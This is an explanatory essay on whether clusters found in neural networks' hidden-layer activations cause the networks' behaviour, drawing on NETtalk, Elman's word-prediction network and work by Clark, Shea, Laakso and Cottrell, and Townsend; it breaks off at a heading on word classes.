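# Whether clusters in a neural network's activations capture what causes its behaviour

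## Clustering a hidden layer and asking whether the clusters are causes

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. Training sets the strengths of these connections. A trained network can turn written words into speech sounds, sort pictures or continue a text, although nobody has written down the rules for doing so. To learn how a network works, researchers often record its internal activity and sort the recordings into groups. If the activity for "dog" is more like the activity for "cat" than the activity for "run", they may say the network has one state for nouns and another for verbs.

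Clustering a hidden layer's activations dates from the 1980s and from connectionism, the research programme that models perception, language and memory with neural networks. Researchers now use related methods to interpret large language models, the networks behind chatbots. They disagree about whether the clusters help cause the network's behaviour or only accompany it, as open umbrellas accompany wet pavements without wetting them.

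### Units, weights and activation space

Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a weight, which can be positive or negative. One unit's influence on another is its activation times the weight of the connection between them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit adds up the influences that reach it and passes the total, E, through an activation function, often the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−E)). The result is close to 0 when E is very negative and approaches 1 when E is large and positive.

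Units are arranged in layers, with an input layer that holds a coded version of the data, an output layer that holds the answer, and one or more hidden layers between them. The connectionist networks of the 1980s mostly learned by backpropagation. This procedure compares the output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The weights start at small random values, so two networks with the same design and the same training data usually finish with different weights.

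For a single input, the output values of all the units in one layer form a list called the activation vector. If a layer has two units whose outputs are 0.2 and 0.7, its activation vector is (0.2, 0.7), which is a point in a plane. With eighty units, the vector is a point in an eighty-dimensional space, where distances are just as easy to compute. The space containing these points is called the layer's activation space. A cluster is a group of activation vectors that are closer to each other than to the rest, under a distance measure the analyst chooses. A partition divides the whole space into regions, each of which the analyst treats as one state. Both descriptions are coarse because they treat many different activation vectors as the same state.

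Besides clustering, researchers can get a coarse description of a layer by training a probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the layer's activation vectors. If its predictions are accurate on new inputs, the vectors carry information about that property.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a direction and, if those inputs have something in common, treat the direction as a feature, meaning that it represents one property.

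Clustering is the simplest of these methods, and the argument about causes began with it. Researchers started using it because their networks had become too large to inspect by eye. In many early models, a person could work out what a hidden unit did by looking at its activations and weights. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a study of a network that reads English aloud, notes that this becomes difficult or impossible with hundreds of hidden units and tens or hundreds of thousands of weights.

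### Building a cluster tree

The usual procedure is agglomerative clustering of a hidden layer's activation vectors. The analyst freezes the weights of a trained network, runs a set of inputs through it and records the layer's activation vector for each one. Where many inputs belong to one class, such as the same word in different sentences, the analyst may average their vectors. The analyst then computes the distance between every pair of vectors and joins the two nearest into a group. After computing the distance from this group to each remaining vector, the analyst joins the nearest pair again, and repeats the process until one group contains everything. A tree shows the order of the joins, with each join drawn at a height equal to the distance between the two items joined.

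Suppose a hidden layer has two units, and four words produce these activation vectors: dog (0.9, 0.1), cat (0.8, 0.2), run (0.1, 0.9) and eat (0.2, 0.7). The straight-line, or Euclidean, distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each unit. Dog and cat differ by 0.1 on each unit, so their distance is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. The distances for all six pairs are as follows.

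| | cat | run | eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.14 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| cat | | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| run | | | 0.22 |

Dog and cat are nearest and merge first, at a distance of 0.14. Run and eat merge next, at 0.22. The four distances between the two pairs are 1.13, 0.92, 0.99 and 0.78, so the pairs merge at the average, 0.96. An analyst who cuts the tree anywhere between 0.22 and 0.96 gets two clusters and will be tempted to label them "nouns" and "verbs". The analyst adds those labels, which are not part of the eight numbers.

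One of several decisions behind this result is how to measure distance. If the analyst adds up the absolute differences instead (the L1 distance), the joins come at 0.2, 0.3 and an average of 1.35, and the tree has the same shape. That agreement is common but not guaranteed. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, tried both on a network with 300 hidden units that reads English words aloud, and also found similar trees.

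We also have to choose a linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two groups. The example used the average over all pairs. Single linkage uses the closest pair, which would put the last join at 0.78, and complete linkage uses the farthest, which would put it at 1.13. With four points, the choice changes only the join height. With hundreds of points, it can change which groups form, because single linkage lets a chain of close neighbours grow into one long cluster, while complete linkage favours compact clusters.

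The analyst also chooses the number of clusters by deciding where to cut the tree. Agglomerative clustering returns a tree even when the points form no groups. In Bullinaria's network, the averaged vectors for 65 letter-sound pairings were on average 4.0 apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. Nearly all the vectors were about equally far from each other, and Bullinaria remarked that clustering made little sense there, even though much of the tree looked sensible.

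Averaging over contexts is the easiest decision to overlook. If a word's vector is (0.9, 0.1) in half its uses and (0.1, 0.9) in the other half, its average is (0.5, 0.5), a vector the network never produces for that word.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, made the first well-known use of the method. Their network, NETtalk, took in seven letters of text at a time and was trained to produce the phoneme (the elementary speech sound) for the middle one, with the other six as context. It had 203 input units (29 for each of the seven letters), 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. Of the output units, 21 stood for articulatory features such as voicing or tongue position, and five for stress and syllable boundaries.

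Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network that had reached 95% correct phonemes on the 1,000 most common English words. About a fifth of its hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities at once, so the units could not be interpreted one at a time. The researchers averaged the hidden activation vectors for each letter-to-sound correspondence, such as all cases where the letter "c" sounds as /k/. They then clustered the resulting 79 vectors, each with 80 numbers, using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

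The highest split in the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Below that split, vowels grouped by letter, while consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights had nothing visible in common, and no hidden unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another, but the trees were the same apart from details. They concluded that researchers should look for what stays constant across networks at the level of functional groups of units, rather than single units or connections.

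The split between vowels and consonants also matched the network's behaviour. Early in training, the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, and after training it seldom confused the two classes. This is a little less surprising than it looks, because the target code used in training already kept the classes largely apart. It gave vowels a height (high, medium or low) and most consonants a type such as stop, nasal or fricative. The network still had to learn which letters in which contexts belong to each class.

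### Elman's word-prediction network

The network in Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) had no such hint. Elman gave it a memory of earlier words by adding context units, which held a copy of the hidden layer's activations from the previous step. At each step, the hidden layer therefore received both the current word and its own previous state. The network's task was to predict the next word.

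A program wrote 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, following templates such as human noun, verb of eating, food noun. The sentences were joined into a stream of 27,354 words with no marks between them. Each word had a code of 31 digits, all zero except one, so no two words had similar codes. The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 150 context units and 31 output units, and it went through the stream six times. No one can predict the next word in such a stream with certainty, so Elman compared the network's output with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. The cosine between the two, which is 1 when they are in exact proportion, averaged 0.916.

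Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again, averaged each word's hidden activation vectors over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages. The clusters separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that never do and those that sometimes do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate nouns into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Breakable things and foods also formed their own groups. These groupings came from word order alone, since the network had no access to anything the words refer to.

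In a footnote, Elman reports a warning from Tony Plate about averaging the hidden vectors. Each vector depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns follow different words than verbs do. The averages for two nouns will therefore be similar because their contexts are similar, which could happen even in a network that has learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all of the more than 27,000 individual vectors. No occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch, and the upper part of the tree came out as before. This shows that averaging did not create the groups, but finding out how much of the grouping is due to learning would require the same analysis of an untrained network.

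Elman also gave the trained network 10,000 sentences in which an invented word, "zog", replaced "man" throughout. Without further training, the averaged vector for "zog" took the position in the tree that "man" had held. Since training had never adjusted the network to "zog", that position must have come mainly from the words before it. Elman concluded that these hidden vectors are not word representations in the ordinary sense, because each one also records what came before the word. In the full tree, occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence are mostly in one sub-branch and those at the end are mostly in another. The same layer therefore yields two clusters, or 29, or thousands, depending on where one cuts the tree.

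### Clark's comparison with a competence theory

Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, recalls why these trees attracted philosophers. Connectionists worked with weights, activations and error surfaces, while philosophers of mind worked with concepts, rules and beliefs, and little connected the two. A tree with "noun" and "verb" on its branches seemed to provide a link. (Thornton himself came to doubt the link, because Finch and Chater had recovered similar word classes from the statistics of ordinary text, without a network.) The philosopher Andy Clark, as quoted by Thornton, held that a fully interpreted cluster analysis is "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory".

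A competence theory describes what a system has mastered and leaves open how the system does it step by step. The standard example is a grammar, which specifies which sentences of a language are well formed and what structure they have, but not the order in which a listener's brain works that out. Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, describes such a model as the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. It may specify much more than which answer goes with which question, and it is useful because it identifies a class of processing strategies by the properties they share.

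A description of a class of strategies should apply to networks with different weights. The trees seemed to qualify because Sejnowski and Rosenberg found the same hierarchy in three such networks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks of the same design that start from different random weights often perform a task equally well and divide their hidden activation space in similar ways.

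But a competence theory can relate to the machinery in more than one way. Clark explains that on the classical view, actual processing depends on explicit or tacit knowledge of the theory, so a speaker in some sense draws on the rules of grammar. On a connectionist view that Clark credits to Paul Smolensky and calls "Newtonian", the theory describes an idealised part of what the network does, but such knowledge does not explain the network's behaviour. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" alternative, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the theory.

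If a cluster analysis resembles a competence theory, it is ambiguous in the same way. "This network has a noun cluster" could mean that the network's processing depends on the cluster, or that the network mostly behaves as if it did. Clark's comparison supports using the trees as descriptions but leaves open whether they capture what causes the network's behaviour.

There is evidence that networks can behave similarly without having similar clusters. McClelland and co-workers trained an Elman network on strings from a finite-state grammar, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which every legal string follows a path along the arrows. The network could learn to accept legal strings and reject others without error. When it had the minimum number of hidden units, its hidden patterns corresponded to the grammar's nodes. This correspondence was not necessary for perfect performance, so perfect performance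 alone does not show that a network has one cluster per node.

### Three claims about a cluster

Testing whether a cluster is a cause requires a definition of cause, and one based on intervention suits networks. X is a cause of Y if changing X, while leaving alone everything that does not depend on X, would change Y. To find out whether a drug lowers fever, for example, a doctor gives it to some patients and withholds it from others, rather than just observing who happens to take it. The experiment is unusually clean in a network, because the researcher can run "dog" through the first layers, replace the hidden activation vector with another one, let the later layers compute from there and look at the output.

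By this definition, the hidden layer as a whole is nearly always a cause of the output. The dispute is over whether its clusters are causes, and three claims about them are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that the network tends to behave in a given way when its activation vector falls in a given cluster. This is clearly true of Sejnowski and Rosenberg's vowel cluster, since the network outputs vowels for inputs in that cluster. Observation is enough to establish this correlation, which would also hold if the cluster and the behaviour were separate effects of the input.

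A stronger claim is that the later layers use the distinction the cluster marks, meaning that they respond to it. Whether they do depends on the readout, which is whatever the later layers compute from this layer's activations. In the example of dog, cat, run and eat, we can add a single output unit that switches on when its total input exceeds 0, with weights of +1 from the first hidden unit and −1 from the second. The totals are 0.8 for dog, 0.6 for cat, −0.8 for run and −0.5 for eat. The unit therefore switches on for the nouns and stays off for the verbs, so this readout uses the distinction in the tree.

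With both outgoing weights changed to +1 and the threshold to 0.95, the totals are 1.0 for "dog", "cat" and "run", and 0.9 for "eat". The output unit now groups "run" with the two nouns and leaves "eat" by itself. The activation vectors and the tree are unchanged. Because the tree contains no information about the outgoing weights, it cannot be used to tell the two networks apart.

Something like this happens in real networks. Bullinaria's reading network pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly, including the irregular ones. When he clustered the hidden vectors for 72 words with the single vowel "i", they separated into what looked like a long-"i" branch and a short-"i" branch. But "give", which has a short vowel, was in the long branch with "gibe", and "pint", which has a long vowel, was in the short branch with "tint". All the words ending in "-ind", such as "kind", were also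 in the wrong branch. The clusters followed the spelling rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel, but the output layer still got the exceptions right. Bullinaria's explanation is that the network doesn't use Euclidean distance, or any other distance, between hidden vectors. Its output weights pick out particular directions in the space, and two vectors can be close overall but far apart along one of those directions.

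Shultz and Elman also note, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, that a single unit's large activation may contribute little to the output if it passes through a small weight. They therefore analysed contributions, an idea they took from earlier work by Sanger. A contribution is the activation multiplied by the outgoing weight, with the sign adjusted so that a positive number pushes the output towards the right answer. Their networks also had connections that skip layers, so some of the influence on the output bypasses the hidden layer being clustered, and that layer's activations give a partial picture at best.

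The strongest claim is that cluster membership is the right level at which to describe the cause. For this to be true, later layers must respond to the distinction between clusters but not to differences within a cluster. The readout with weights +1 and −1 and the threshold at 0 meets both conditions. If a researcher replaces the vector for dog with the vector for cat, the output stays on, and if she replaces it with the vector for run, the output goes off. Membership of the noun cluster is therefore exactly what causes the output, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 has no effect. Without the threshold, the total itself could set the pitch of a tone, and dog and cat would then produce different notes. The readout would still use the noun-verb distinction, but the cluster would be too coarse to be the cause of the note.

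The example also shows that the right level depends on the effect being explained. NETtalk's vowel cluster may cause the network to produce a vowel, but it could not cause the network to produce the vowel in "bet" rather than the one in "bite", since both lie inside the cluster.

Another difficulty is that researchers can't set a cluster directly. They have to set a specific activation vector, chosen from the many that belong to the cluster. An instruction such as "put the network in its noun state" is therefore well defined only if all of those vectors lead to the same behaviour. Otherwise, any causal claim that rests on the instruction is ambiguous. Formal accounts of abstraction make this requirement testable.

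The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) that a description of a system's internal states is useful only if it maps onto causal processes within the mechanism. A cluster that merely correlates with behaviour would not meet this requirement.

### Why the weights do not close the question

A network's weights and input determine all its activations and outputs. NETtalk, for example, computes a letter's pronunciation from seven characters and 18,629 weights, without using clusters. On one view, this settles the question, because the weights are the cause and clusters only help people understand a calculation with too many numbers to keep in mind.

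The calculation is complete, but it does not show which differences matter. In a damage experiment, Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5 to every weight of a highly trained network, whose weights had an average size of 0.8, and performance hardly suffered. Most of the precision in the weights was therefore irrelevant to whether the network pronounced words correctly, so naming the exact weights as the cause of a correct pronunciation includes a great deal of detail that could have been different without changing the result.

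The list is also specific to one network. Three versions of NETtalk pronounce English with entirely different weights. A separate calculation explains each network's performance, but none identifies what the networks have in common. If all three keep vowels apart from consonants for a shared reason, that reason has to be stated in coarser terms than weights. Clusters may not be the right terms, since the networks might share a hierarchy of clusters and also share something else that causes their behaviour.

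People use coarse descriptions of a network to predict what it will do with untried inputs and to change what it does. A cluster that only correlates with the behaviour will be useful for prediction while new inputs resemble the old ones, but may fail without warning when they don't. Bullinaria's tree, for example, would predict a long vowel for "give". Such a cluster is even less useful for changing the behaviour, because moving a vector across its boundary may not change anything.

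The weights settle the question in principle, because they determine what would happen under every possible intervention on the hidden layer, but the answer can be hard to read from them. For a readout with two weights and a threshold, a line of arithmetic shows whether the output follows the cluster boundaries. For 80 hidden units and 26 outputs, someone has to move a hidden vector from one cluster to another and observe what the network does next. Neither of the founding studies reported doing this. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged weights at random, and Elman swapped one word for another at the input.

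## The argument that clusters are a network's working units

The way networks are built may give a reason to expect clusters to matter, so one can argue that they do without changing a hidden vector to test it. The fullest argument of this kind is in Shea's thesis. Shea (2007) defended the same position in a journal article, *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*.

Shea argues that the vehicles of content in a network's hidden layer are clusters. A vehicle of content is a physical state that carries a meaning, as ink on a page carries the meaning of a word. Connectionists agreed that the vehicles in a hidden layer were spread over many units, but they seldom said exactly what those vehicles were.

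Shea is arguing against a sceptic who thinks that networks work by "brute associationism". On this view, a network has enough adjustable weights to fit its training examples, and nothing more can be said about how it does the task. Shea replies that trained networks often respond correctly to inputs they were not trained on, which would be mysterious if they had only fitted the examples.

### What a description of the hidden layer has to do

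Shea sets four requirements for a description that could explain this success. It must abstract from the weights and activation vectors of any particular network. It must still concern the mechanism, so that the network's units and weights determine whether it is true. It must be able to apply to other networks trained on the same task, and it must help explain why the network succeeds on new inputs.

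Shea is looking for a description that falls between a list of weights and a table of inputs and outputs. A list of weights describes only one network, as the different versions of NETtalk showed, and the table leaves out the mechanism.

In the 1990s, researchers usually took single units to be a network's working units. They gave each hidden unit a meaning based on the inputs that activated it, and read each activation vector as a weighted combination of these meanings. Shea calls this the microfeatural assumption and thinks it fails. The inputs that activate one unit are often so varied that only a long "this or that or the other" description covers them. Adding a unit changes the meaning of every vector in the layer, and two networks rarely end up with matching units. Shea also thinks it absurd that the method assigns meanings to an untrained network with random weights, which it does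 because every unit responds to some inputs more than others.

In a later paper, *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea describes a colour-classifying network in which a single input unit has no meaning of its own. The network's 96 input units hold twelve measurements of reflected light, each written as an eight-digit binary number. Each unit holds only one of the eight digits needed to give a measurement.

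Shea finds the clusters in the usual way, but uses only the training inputs that the trained network classifies correctly. The vectors in a cluster have to be close together only relative to the spread of all the vectors in that layer.

Shea then offers two versions of the proposal. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the centres of the clusters, and any other activation vector is a mixture of these centres, so different vectors still count as different states. In the radical version, all the vectors in a cluster count as the same state, and we can describe the network as turning inputs into clusters and clusters into outputs, without mentioning activations. He compares this with a digital computer, in which any voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts might count as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1, and we can describe the program without mentioning voltages.

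Shea points out that the comparison is inexact. A computer's circuits are designed so that the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 volts has no effect on the next step, but an activation's position within its cluster may well affect the next layer. Where it does, he allows a second, finer level of description beneath the clusters. This is a large concession if we want to know what causes the output, because the finer level applies exactly where the cluster is too coarse to be the cause.

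### From nearness to similar treatment

Why should distance between activation vectors have anything to do with mechanism? Shea's reason is that two nearby vectors are similar starting points for the next step of the calculation. After training, the weights stay fixed, so any difference in what the next layer receives must come from a difference between the hidden vectors. If that difference is small, its effect should be small too. He makes the argument in words, but a standard inequality states it exactly:

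‖Wh − Wh′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖h − h′‖

Here h and h′ are the hidden layer's activation vectors for two inputs, and W is the matrix of weights from the hidden layer to the next layer. Wh is the list of totals that the next layer's units receive when the hidden vector is h. Bars around a vector denote its length, so ‖h − h′‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two hidden vectors and ‖Wh − Wh′‖ is the distance between the two lists of totals. ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector, so the distance between the lists of totals is at most ‖W‖ times the distance between the hidden vectors. If the next layer uses the S-shaped activation function, its outputs differ by at most a quarter of that amount, because the curve's slope never exceeds 1/4.

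We can check this on the readout with weights +1 and −1 that separated dog and cat from run and eat. The largest stretching factor for this W is √2 (about 1.41). The vectors for dog and cat are 0.14 apart, so their totals can differ by at most 0.2, and they do differ by 0.2 (0.8 against 0.6). The inequality also covers vectors that nobody has recorded. Any vector within 0.14 of dog's must produce a total of at least 0.6, which is well above the threshold of 0, so the output unit will switch on. Shea's argument therefore works for a small cluster far from the threshold.

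The argument needs both conditions. If the stretching factor were 30, two vectors 0.14 apart could produce totals that differ by 4.2, enough to move an S-shaped unit's output from 0.11 to 0.89. Two inputs could then get "similar" treatment and still produce opposite answers, as "pint" and "tint" did in Bullinaria's network.

The inequality does not imply that distant vectors have different effects. With both weights at +1, dog and run each produce a total of 1.0, although they are 1.13 apart. Shea accepts that weights can bring distant points together, and says they must do so somewhere, since the network has to collect scattered inputs into the right output groups. He nevertheless calls nearness the only way of ensuring similar treatment in the next stage. He means that nearness is the only way that works whatever the weights are, which is correct. But a trained network has particular weights,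 and these may give many distant vectors similar effects.

The step from nearness to clusters needs a further premise. The inequality is equally true of an untrained network, and of a layer whose vectors form no groups. It also applies to two neighbouring vectors on opposite sides of a cluster boundary, so the network should treat them similarly, just as it does two neighbours inside the cluster. Shea therefore adds a premise about training. Training has to bring the inputs for each answer together at the output layer, and he expects it to do some of this in the hidden layers. This is plausible and has been found in many trained networks, but nothing in the architecture guarantees it.

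Shea recognised part of the difficulty, which is that the same distance may matter a lot in one region of activation space and hardly at all in another. He suggested an optional refinement called processing topography analysis. The analyst would take points throughout the space, including points that no input produces, and measure how much a small step from each one changes the next layer's response. Places where small steps make a large difference would mark boundaries. The analyst would then merge clusters that lie in one continuous region and split any cluster that a boundary crosses, while checking that the resulting groups still have reasonably simple meanings. Shea had not tried this on a network. If the results disagreed with ordinary clustering, the causal argument would be a reason to prefer the new boundaries, because they reflect what the next layer does with the vectors.

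### Success on new inputs

The other half of Shea's case concerns generalisation. When a trained network meets a new input, the hidden vector often falls in an existing cluster. The input's code may be unlike any in the training set, but from the hidden layer onwards the network handles it as it handled the training inputs in that cluster. Shea thinks this happens too regularly to be luck, so the new input must share some task-relevant property with the old ones.

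He takes a cluster to represent the property that its inputs share, that distinguishes them from inputs in the other clusters, and that is relevant to the properties the output layer represents. This property need not be one of the output properties. For example, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to answer questions about family relationships, and its internal states became sensitive to age and nationality, which the training data never stated. Under this rule, the network misrepresents a new input if the input falls in a cluster but lacks the cluster's property.

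Failures can be explained in the same way. Shea retells a well-known story, never published by the researchers concerned, about a network that learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks but failed on a new batch. The original tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to tell morning light from afternoon light. An analyst who looked only at the original photographs could have labelled its states "tank" and "no tank" without meeting a counterexample.

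Generalisation is weaker evidence about causes than Shea's use of it suggests. A new input's resemblance to the training inputs could both put it in their cluster and lead the network to the right answer, even if the later layers used some aspect of the vector other than its cluster membership.

### Comparing networks with different units

The requirement that a description carry over to other networks had already caused a dispute. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed what became known as state-space semantics, in which an activation vector's meaning depends on its position in activation space, and nearby vectors have similar meanings. In his early examples, each axis stood for a property. A colour was a point whose coordinates gave the strength of light in several wavelength bands.

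Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that such positions can only be compared within one space, and your brain and mine have different numbers of neurons and different connections. Before asking whether your concept of a dog occupies the same position as mine, we have to know whether our spaces have the same axes. Since the axes stand for properties, we have to know whether they have the same meanings, but sameness of meaning is what the theory set out to explain. Fodor and Lepore also objected that if the meaning of each thought depends on its relations to all the others, two people could hardly ever share a thought.

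Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered with a measurement that doesn't depend on the axes. They ran the same inputs through two networks, computed the distance between every pair of hidden vectors within each network, and correlated the two lists of distances. For m inputs, each list has m(m − 1)/2 distances, or 196,251 for the 627 colour samples they used. The correlation is 1 if the distances in one network are proportional to those in the other, and about 0 if the two lists are unrelated. Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces doesn't change the correlation, and the two layers can have different numbers of units.

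Their networks sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple from measurements of reflected light. In one experiment, the networks all had three hidden units, but each received the samples in one of four codes. The "real" code gave twelve numbers between 0 and 1, and the binary code spread the same numbers over 96 digits. The Gaussian code turned each number into a bump of activity across five units. The sequential code left out these numbers and gave only the sample's place in a list, from 001 to 627, which was still of some use because the list was sorted by colour.

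Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code. Networks that shared a code had correlations above 0.87. Networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian codes had correlations above 0.8 across codes, and their correlations with the sequential networks were somewhat lower. The agreement across codes is less surprising because the codes themselves were alike. The distances between inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian codes, and about 0.6 between the binary code and each of those two.

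In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn. For both the real code (now with 61 numbers) and the sequential code, the rest had an average correlation of 0.934 with networks of other sizes trained on the same code. The hidden layers' distances had correlations of only 0.23 and 0.33 with the input distances, so the hidden layers were not just copying the inputs. But the correlation between networks trained on the real code and those trained on the sequential code was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason.

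The correlation is low even though both groups of networks had learned to sort the same samples into the same five colours. If each network had formed five tight colour clusters, pairs of samples of the same colour would be close together in both groups and other pairs far apart. That alone would tend to push the correlation well above 0.3. Apparently networks can reach much the same answers even when their hidden layers arrange the samples rather differently.

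Laakso and Cottrell published a fuller version of the study in 2000. They compared the rank order of the distances and, as Shea reports, found high agreement between all the trained networks with at least three hidden units. Churchland adopted their method and revised his theory so that a point's meaning depended on its position relative to the other meaningful points and on its causal relations to the environment, rather than on the axes.

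Fodor and Lepore disagreed, arguing that each additional hidden unit must add a component of meaning, and that "wet and drinkable" is not the same concept as "wet and drinkable and H₂O". On this view, layers of different sizes could never have the same content. They added that calling two contents similar makes no sense unless two contents could be identical.

Shea thinks that the argument about layer size depends on the microfeatural assumption. If single units have no meanings, adding a unit does not add a meaning. A layer with three units and a layer with ten can each have a cluster that contains the red samples, and both clusters then represent red. He agrees with Fodor and Lepore that similarity requires the possibility of identity, and on his theory two clusters have the same content when his rule assigns them the same property. Distances between vectors are used only to identify the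 clusters, so two networks can share contents even if their clusters are arranged differently.

That reply works, but it leaves the distance measurements with a smaller role. Shea accepts that two networks could score highly without having any clusters, if they spread their inputs out in the same way. Nor does a low score show that they lack clusters with the same content. The measurement, like a cluster tree, also contains no information about the outgoing weights. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a closely related method of the same name, which neuroscientists now use to compare brains and models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain contradictory findings with this method.

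### Polytopes and structural resemblance

If the working units are supposed to be regions that the network treats alike, we could define them by how the network treats them rather than by distance. Azhar (2014) proposes something like this in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*. A polytope is a flat-sided region, like a polygon but in any number of dimensions. Azhar's polytopes are the regions of hidden activation space that lead to a particular output.

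Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, goes through one of Azhar's examples. Two hidden units, with activations h₁ and h₂, feed one output unit through weights of 2 and 3, and the output unit adds a constant of 0.3. The sign of the total determines which of two classes the network chooses. The line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0 is therefore the exact boundary between the classes, and it cuts the plane into two polytopes without any clustering.

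A polytope's content is the class of input that contributes most to the mutual information between classes and polytopes, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Class x and polytope y contribute p(x, y) · log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))], where p(x) is the proportion of all inputs that are in the class, p(y) is the proportion in the polytope, and p(x, y) is the proportion in both. Suppose the inputs are five triangles and five circles, and one polytope contains all the triangles and one circle. The triangles contribute 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.37, and the circle contributes 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.3), or about −0.16. The polytope therefore represents triangles, and the circle counts as a mistake.

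Azhar's regions avoid the gap in the nearness argument because the outgoing weights define them, but they add little information beyond the outputs. Saying that the network answered "triangle" because its hidden vector was in the region that leads to "triangle" hardly explains the answer. Shea's clusters, by contrast, can be intermediate classes that are broader than any one output, such as NETtalk's vowel cluster.

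Recent interpretability research uses "polytope" in another sense. In many modern networks, a unit outputs zero if its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. Wherever the same set of units is switched on, the network computes a single linear function, and these regions are also polytopes. Two vectors in the same polytope go through the same calculation but can have quite different results. *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* uses clustering mainly to pick out small regions of a space divided this way that each have one meaning.

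The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie hold that activation vectors represent in the way that points on a map do, and they reject the idea that a whole region has one content. Cities that are close together have points that are close together on the map, and the pattern of distances as a whole matches the territory. Distances on a map can also represent something other than distance, as when the spacing of lines on a weather map represents differences in air pressure. Similarly, distances between a network's hidden vectors could match how much colours or faces differ. Two vectors in the same cluster may then represent slightly different things, and the arrangement of the clusters becomes part of their content, whereas Shea leaves it out.

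Townsend compared the three theories by training 660 small networks on measurements from colour chips. The networks had between 2 and 25 hidden units, and each learned to classify hue, lightness or saturation. Townsend then applied Laakso and Cottrell's original correlation method at several levels. For the networks trained on the same 627 samples Laakso and Cottrell used, the average correlations were as follows.

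| Distances compared | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples, between networks with the same task | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Category averages, between networks with the same task | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Samples within one category, between networks with the same task | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Category averages and the structure of the colour system | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

For the last row, Townsend placed the five hues at equal intervals around a circle and the levels of lightness and saturation along lines, as in the Munsell colour system. The networks were trained only on each sample's category, without any information that red is nearer to yellow than to green. Networks trained on different tasks with the same samples had much lower correlations, from 0.17 to 0.57, so the arrangement depends on the task.

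Townsend concludes that structural resemblance explains these networks more fully than clusters or polytopes, because both of those theories leave out an arrangement that appears consistently between categories and, to a lesser degree, within them. The conclusion is well supported as an account of what the hidden layer contains, but it does not establish that the networks use the arrangement. They only had to output a category, and Townsend accepts that the finer relations are "unexploited" content, which something else could extract but these networks do not explicitly use. An analyst who wants to explain why a network output "red" may need only the cluster.

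Townsend's own experiments with faces also showed that networks can perform accurately without a shared structure. Networks with small hidden layers learned to sort facial images accurately but had no consistent arrangement, either between the faces of different people or between images of the same person. The arrangements agreed across networks only when the hidden layers were larger, with 80 units.

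Townsend also raises a difficulty for any theory that treats regions as causes. A network transforms one activation vector at a time, not a whole cluster or polytope. One possible reply is that every vector in the region is a vehicle with the same content. Shea's own response, in the thesis, is that the same puzzle arises wherever a science describes a physical system at more than one level, so it is no more of a problem for clusters than for thoughts or genes. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, doubts that we should look for a single kind of vehicle, since one network may contain several.

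In the colour experiments, Townsend also averaged the raw light measurements for each category. The distances between these averages correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the distances between the hidden-layer averages, so a good part of the arrangement was already in the inputs before the networks had learned anything.

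## The objection that clusters describe the training data

Finding a cluster tree in a hidden layer may tell us little about how the network works if the training data alone can produce the whole tree. Critics of Elman's clusters raised this objection in the early 1990s, and researchers have since revived it against sparse autoencoders. In Townsend's colour networks, for example, the data produced much of the arrangement.

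### Word classes from counting neighbours

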